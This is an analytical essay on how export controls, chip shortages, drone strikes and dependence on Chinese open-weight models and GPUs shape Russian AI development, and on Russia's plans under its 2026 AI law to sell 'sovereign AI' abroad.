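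Even if the figure of 9,000 GPUs is right, Microsoft bought about 55 times as many, nearly 500,000, in 2024 alone. But 10,000 to 15,000 H100s would roughly match the machine used to train ChatGPT, so 9,000 good GPUs would be enough for serious work on language models, though not for keeping up with the leaders.

Supply was probably a bigger obstacle than money. At Mironenko's prices, 9,000 top-end GPUs would cost roughly $270 million to $360 million before the smugglers' markup. Sberbank says it invested more than $1 billion in AI in 2024. It had other expenses, but it could presumably have afforded more GPUs if they had been available.

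There is firmer evidence that banned chips reach Russia in some quantity. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL, which it marketed as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, which are more advanced than the H100 and banned from export to Russia. The company's founder admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips", as Sokolov reports. He sees the company's own contribution as the server design, which fits more GPUs on a board than usual. That takes engineering skill, but the machine still depends on Nvidia. The data sheet also does not show how many machines the company can deliver.

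Parallel imports have drawbacks besides the price. Dobrynin notes that the intermediary countries cannot get GPUs quickly or in large quantities, and that Nvidia does not honour the warranty when one burns out in Russia. GPUs in data centres run under heavy load for long periods, so some of each shipment only replaces chips that have failed.

Epifanova predicted that parallel imports would not be enough in the long run, because third countries were becoming afraid of American penalties. Kazakhstan was preparing to track goods in real time to stop their re-export to Russia. Her prediction looks right in 2026, though it took a while to come true. The Russian company Kodik estimates that thousands of GPU servers arrived through parallel imports in 2024, the year after her paper, but only dozens in 2026, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Delivery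 now takes six months instead of two. This is one company's estimate, and hidden trade is hard to count, but if it is even roughly right, Russia has lost most of this supply since 2024.

AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story, similarly reports that Russia's supercomputers for training AI are prewar machines with older Nvidia chips, and that sanctions have halted imports of the American chips needed for training. The claim that imports have halted is inconsistent with the Delta machine and the thousands of servers in 2024, but it may be close to the truth now.

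### Other limits on computing power

Ukrainian drone strikes, as well as sanctions, now limit Russian computing power. In October 2026 drones hit Sberbank and Yandex data centres that held roughly 11 percent of the country's data centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services are running again but that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost 3 percent of the affected cloud customer data. Export controls make any GPU servers destroyed in a strike very hard to replace.

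Russia is also short of electricity. In November 2026 Putin named power, grids and complex components as bottlenecks that would require massive new investment. Western sanctions and Chinese chips would have little effect on power or grids.

After Ukrainian attacks on data centres, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. In principle, this could also give them access to chips that they cannot import. Freedom Holding, a large financial company in Kazakhstan, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips, but there is no sign that Russian companies will be able to use them, and Freedom's head has cut his business ties with Russia. Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will move anything abroad. The decree is awkward for a government whose AI strategy called for keeping data primarily on Russian territory.

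### Can Russia make the chips itself?

Russia plans to master 28-nanometre chip production by 2030. Sokolov points out that this is technology from 2011 and that the world's leading AI companies use 3-nanometre chips. TSMC was already making almost all Baikal and Elbrus processors at 28 nanometres before the invasion, so if the plan succeeds, Russia will be able to produce at home in 2030 roughly what it could order from Taiwan in 2021.

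Reaching the 28-nanometre goal by 2030 would still make Russia more independent, and it would fall within Epifanova's timeframe of five to ten years, but it would not give Russia competitive GPUs for training large models. Even this goal is uncertain, because Russian factories need foreign machines. The main producers of lithography equipment are in the Netherlands and Japan, which have both joined the export controls. The chipmaker Angstrem found it much harder to service its equipment after American restrictions in 2016, and it had gone bankrupt by the time of the 2022 paper.

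### How far behind are Russian models?

If a shortage of computing power holds back Russian AI, its models should lag behind those of other countries. Gref and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, both acknowledged in September 2026 that Russian models lag behind, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). The size of the gap is less clear. Gref gave a figure in Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026), and bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) cited an industry estimate from the newspaper *Kommersant*.

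| Estimated lag | Who made the estimate | What it compares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six months | Russian industry leaders, September 2025 | Russian AI with global competitors | bne IntelliNews |
| About six months | Herman Gref, September 2026 | Russian models with Chinese ones | Computerra |
| Three to five years | A government-founded centre affiliated with the Higher School of Economics, December 2025 | Development of generative AI in Russia with that in the United States and China | Sokolov |
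| "A generation and a half" | Valery Babushkin, author of a book on machine learning | Russian language models with the leading ones | Mironenko |

The shortest estimates come from people who sell the models. Gref has reason to present GigaChat as nearly competitive and to blame the gap on a lack of computing power, since Sberbank and Yandex have asked the state to help pay for more. The university centre has no product to defend, and a state body gains little by making Russia look weak, so its figure deserves some weight. But that figure covers the development of generative AI as a whole, which could include research and infrastructure as well as the quality of the latest chatbot. Babushkin counts generations of models, which do not convert into a fixed number of months. He also expected the gap to widen because high interest rates make large investments expensive, a problem only indirectly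 connected with export controls.

Both short and long estimates of Russia's lag could be right, because a company that adapts a good foreign model can offer something only months behind the leaders, even if it would need years to develop the ability to train such a model itself. A growing number of Russian companies adapt open-source models to the Russian language and their own business instead of training from scratch, but they can catch up this way only as long as foreign developers keep publishing their models. Other companies try to make up for scarce hardware with more efficient algorithms.

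Independent test results for the current GigaChat and Yandex models are hard to find. Dobrynin cites an early 2025 ranking by Chatbot Arena, a platform that compares language models, in which Sberbank's model came 12th and Yandex's 17th out of 44. Those are respectable results for companies with so few GPUs, and they suggest that sanctions have not made Russian models useless. However, the ranks don't show how far these models were behind the best ones, and Sberbank has since replaced its model, most recently with a version of GigaChat that it presented in November 2026.

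## Can Russia rely on China, and can it sell its own AI abroad?

In their 2022 DGAP paper, Epifanova and Dietrich thought Russia was unlikely to shift decisively to Chinese technology, because its IT industry and security services did not trust that technology and new US sanctions on Chinese companies could hurt their Russian customers too. Their main example was 5G. Russian mobile operators had no domestic equipment, and Russia seemed to be seeking a balance among the leading suppliers, Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei. In autumn 2021 Nokia agreed to make base stations with the Russian company Yadro in Dubna, near Moscow, and its Swedish and Chinese rivals were also interested in producing in Russia.

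The invasion ended this balancing. Nokia and Ericsson, which had supplied 60 percent of Russia's 4G network, stopped doing business there. In June 2023 Epifanova wrote that Russia now had "no other choice but to turn to Chinese technologies". This was only a partial change from the 2022 paper, which had left open what role China would play if the crisis with the West grew worse. In 2023 Epifanova still described Russian distrust of Chinese suppliers.

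### Why China would help only within limits

A few weeks before the invasion, Putin and Xi Jinping declared a friendship with "no limits", and in March 2023 they announced new forms of cooperation in AI and other technologies. Epifanova thought it remained to be seen whether this was more than an empty statement.

Her main reason was the risk of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on companies in third countries that deal with sanctioned parties. Large Chinese technology companies could lose profitable markets in Europe and the United States. Huawei's revenue had already fallen sharply after the United States cut it off from American chips and software in 2020. After the invasion, Huawei quietly stopped importing base stations for Russian operators and closed the Moscow division that sold data storage and telecoms equipment. Even before the war, it had withdrawn its own cloud service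 from Russia for fear of further sanctions and become a partner of Sberbank's cloud company instead.

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, also pulled back from Russia. Its Russian revenue fell by more than two thirds in 2022, to 2.8 billion roubles, which ZTE blamed in its financial statement on restrictions caused by sanctions. The United States had once banned American suppliers from dealing with ZTE because it violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

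Chinese chipmakers have behaved the same way. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that the Russian government explored moving production of the Baikal and Elbrus processors to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. Both were unwilling to make chips for Russia because they feared secondary sanctions.

Epifanova contrasts these companies with "second-tier" Chinese firms, which have less business in the West and took over the customers that Western companies left behind. She reports that Chinese brands had up to 70 percent of the Russian smartphone market in early 2023, up from 50 percent the year before. But one of the brands she names is Xiaomi, a global company with large sales in Europe. The kind of product may therefore matter as much as the size of the company, since an ordinary phone is less sensitive than a base station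 or an advanced processor. She also notes that these phones run Google's Android, so Russians who bought them still depended on American technology.

China also withholds technology from Russia for reasons other than fear of sanctions. It banned the supply of Loongson processors to Russia, although they use a Chinese architecture, because its own military industry relies on them and the government considers them too strategically important to export. Epifanova argues that Beijing has no interest in a technologically strong neighbour. In her view, China sees Russia as a market with little competition, a source of skilled people and an instrument against the West. The Loongson ban is good evidence that China protects its military technology, but many states do that even with close partners, so the ban does not show that China wants to keep Russian civilian AI weak.

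The distrust was mutual. According to media reports that Epifanova cites, senior officials in Russia's digital ministry warned that too much dependence on Chinese companies could compromise the country's security. She concludes that Russia chose to admit only smaller and less advanced Chinese suppliers. This is hard to separate from her other explanation, that Huawei was leaving anyway, because Russia would then have had no need to keep it out.

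### Does Russian AI depend on China's contest with the United States?

Epifanova argues that the future of Russian AI depends directly on how well China withstands American technology restrictions. China was the obvious place for Russia to look for substitute GPUs, but the American licence requirement for advanced GPUs applied to China too. In early 2023 the United States also agreed with Japan and the Netherlands to keep the latest chipmaking machines from China. Epifanova thought China might need years to replace this equipment. Until then, helping Russia could provoke sanctions that would threaten China's own AI development.

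The argument makes sense for hardware, but Chinese success would not guarantee Russia a supply of chips. If China made all its own advanced chips, it would have less to fear from Washington, but on Epifanova's account it would still not want to strengthen Russia. It might also need the chips at home.

China has coped fairly well with American chip restrictions so far. In 2024 Huawei told potential customers that its Ascend 910C processor was on a par with Nvidia's H100, though that was a sales claim. Explaining in September 2026 why Russian models were behind Chinese ones, Gref said that companies in China were not short of computing capacity, *Kommersant* reported. If that is even roughly true, Russia's own access to chips now limits its AI more than American restrictions on China do.

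### What open-weight models change

Epifanova's examples of Chinese help in 2023 were physical goods such as phones, base stations and processors. Since then, Russia has gained a great deal from Chinese open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model learned during training, for anyone to download. A Russian company can run such a model on its own servers and continue training it on Russian text. It needs no contract with the Chinese developer and no decision by Beijing to help Russia, so the threat of secondary sanctions has much less effect. The developer also cannot switch off a downloaded model.

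The best-documented case of a Russian company building on Chinese models is T-Bank, a large private bank formerly called Tinkoff. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the bank states that its T-lite model builds on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that T-pro 2.0 builds on Qwen 3. It continued the training with Russian web pages, books, code and its own data. According to The Russia Program, T-Bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training one from scratch. The same article describes models from Yandex and Sberbank as "reportedly" based on Chinese ones too, but that claim deserves little weight without documentation from the developers or a named technical analysis.

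Many Russian companies use Chinese models directly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of the telecoms company MTS's cloud service used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. *Kommersant*, which collected the data, attributes the demand to the models' low cost, their openness and the option to run them in a closed environment, where a company's data does not leave its own systems.

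Yandex AI Studio, Yandex's platform for business customers, offers both Russian and foreign models. *Kommersant* reports that its customers used 597 billion tokens in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier.

| Models on Yandex AI Studio | Share of tokens | Approximate number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's own | 54% | 322 billion |
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | 21.2% | 127 billion |
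| DeepSeek (China) | 13.5% | 81 billion |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, United States) | 7.5% | 45 billion |

Chinese models account for about 35 percent on Yandex's platform, which is a lot given that Yandex sells rival models. Yandex's own models still lead there, so Russian businesses have not abandoned domestic AI. American models also have a share. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Russian companies could switch to DeepSeek or OpenAI's open models, whereas a company that loses its chip supplier may have no alternative.

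Russian companies still depend on new releases, because a downloaded copy of Qwen will keep working but gradually fall behind. The AI export controls that China drafted in October 2026 exempt technology that is already public, so Russian companies could keep using their current models under them. The controls could, however, make it harder to obtain technology that Chinese developers have not published. Sberbank has called open models a tool of influence on the world market, according to Vedomosti.

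Russian policy on foreign models is not entirely consistent. In November 2025 Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin said that Russia needed at least two or three original models, rather than "retrained foreign models", for sensitive areas like healthcare, education and online public services, as Bryanski reported in *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*. Russia's first federal AI law, which Putin signed in July 2026, is more permissive. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*, the law covers models with at least one billion parameters and creates two special categories. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it completely. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign components if the Russian developer controls them.

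A model built on Qwen could presumably qualify as a national model if it met the other requirements. Allowing this is a sensible compromise for a country short of computing power, but it makes for a very loose definition of "national". Stricter rules on which models qualify are due in March 2027.

### Chinese chips in Russian data centres

Free models still need hardware to run. Every answer takes computing power, so a company with more users needs more chips. ComNews' *Российские компании массово перешли на китайские LLM* (2026) notes that the growing use of Chinese models has made technological dependence and the shortage of computing capacity more pressing. Open models do spare Russia the huge initial training run, and it can do much of the remaining work with fewer or weaker chips.

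Some of these chips now come from China. The state-owned bank VTB began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. VTB calls this a pilot and is using the GPUs for computer vision, speech recognition, text analysis and generative models. Vadim Kulik, a senior VTB executive, said that they worked reliably and needed few changes to the bank's systems. But an engineer who knows how Russia assembles its top supercomputers told T-invariant that using Chinese GPUs for tasks like video recognition was quite feasible, while creating one's own models on them was significantly harder. He also mentioned difficulties in adapting software.

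In her 2023 paper, Epifanova saw no sign that Beijing would support Russia's development of emerging technologies, so VTB's pilot goes further than the paper would suggest. However, a sale to a bank is not state support, and the size of the order is unclear. VTB's statements in the article also do not name the manufacturer of the GPUs. A sale by Huawei would count against Epifanova's argument, but a sale by a small company with no Western customers would fit it.

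In May 2026 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that it too was looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat models. The search suggests that Sberbank was short of chips and that Chinese companies were not selling their best processors freely to Russia.

Research cooperation is easier to arrange. Sberbank has planned joint research with Chinese scientists. Moscow State University and the Beijing Institute of Technology run a joint university in Shenzhen, which reported in November 2025 that it had set up a laboratory for AI algorithms. VTB considered opening an AI centre in China, where Russian and Chinese specialists could develop and test devices, from smart watches to machine tools, without importing them into Russia. Such projects can spread knowledge and may give researchers access to better equipment in China, but they do little to help a Russian company that has to keep its customers'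 data in Russia.

### Digital non-alignment

In 2022, Epifanova and Dietrich wrote that Russia wanted to lead a self-proclaimed "digital non-alignment movement" of countries that had little chance of digital independence but did not want to rely on the United States or China. They expected Russia to look for customers in markets with little software competition. Russian software companies earned about 13 percent of their turnover in North America, 12 percent in Europe and 7 percent in the post-Soviet states, while Asia, Africa and the Middle East accounted for only a modest share.

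They were right about Russia's intentions. The 2026 AI law makes promoting Russian AI abroad one of its aims and part of the country's international policy on AI. The Atlantic Council notes that in June 2026 Vedyakhin told Reuters the bank was targeting poorer states in Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania that want a home-grown AI system but can't afford to develop one. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and customers could adapt them to local needs.

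Chinese open models are also cheap and adaptable, which weakens this offer. Russian companies benefit from these models at home but have to compete with them abroad, where a government with a few good engineers can download Qwen without asking Moscow or Beijing. Sberbank would have to sell something more, such as installation, training or work on languages that the big developers neglect.

It is also unclear how much sovereignty the customer would get. The Atlantic Council points out that the law does not settle whether a foreign government would receive a copy of the model to run and change on its own computers, or only access to a service in Russia. If it received only access, the Russian provider could control updates, content filters and customer data, and suspend the service. The law requires sovereign and national models to generate answers and store data in Russian-owned data centres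 inside Russia. If that rule also applied to exports, the buyer would only exchange one foreign provider for another. A Russian model built on Qwen and running on Chinese GPUs would also poorly suit a country that wanted to avoid depending on China.

Russia may have more to offer governments that want control over information. Epifanova and Dietrich thought its internet censorship system could appeal to authoritarian states because it was cheaper and technically simpler than China's. The AI law extends similar controls to language models by requiring both special categories to pass a state check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian buyer could ask for a system that suppresses opposition content or flags users who ask sensitive questions. That is plausible, but Russia is not known to have sold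 such a system.

There is little evidence that Russia has sold its AI abroad. In June 2026 Vedyakhin said that Russia was negotiating a joint venture based on GigaChat, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). In late November he still described the prospects for exports to the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, as promising. The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Vedyakhin Assesses Prospects for Exporting Russian AI Solutions to BRICS Countries* mentions growing demand and cooperation between states, but no customer. The Atlantic Council does not name a signed contract or a working system abroad either. Russia is promoting its AI as a way to achieve digital non-alignment, but these accounts confirm no buyer. Governments buy slowly,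 so a deal could still follow.
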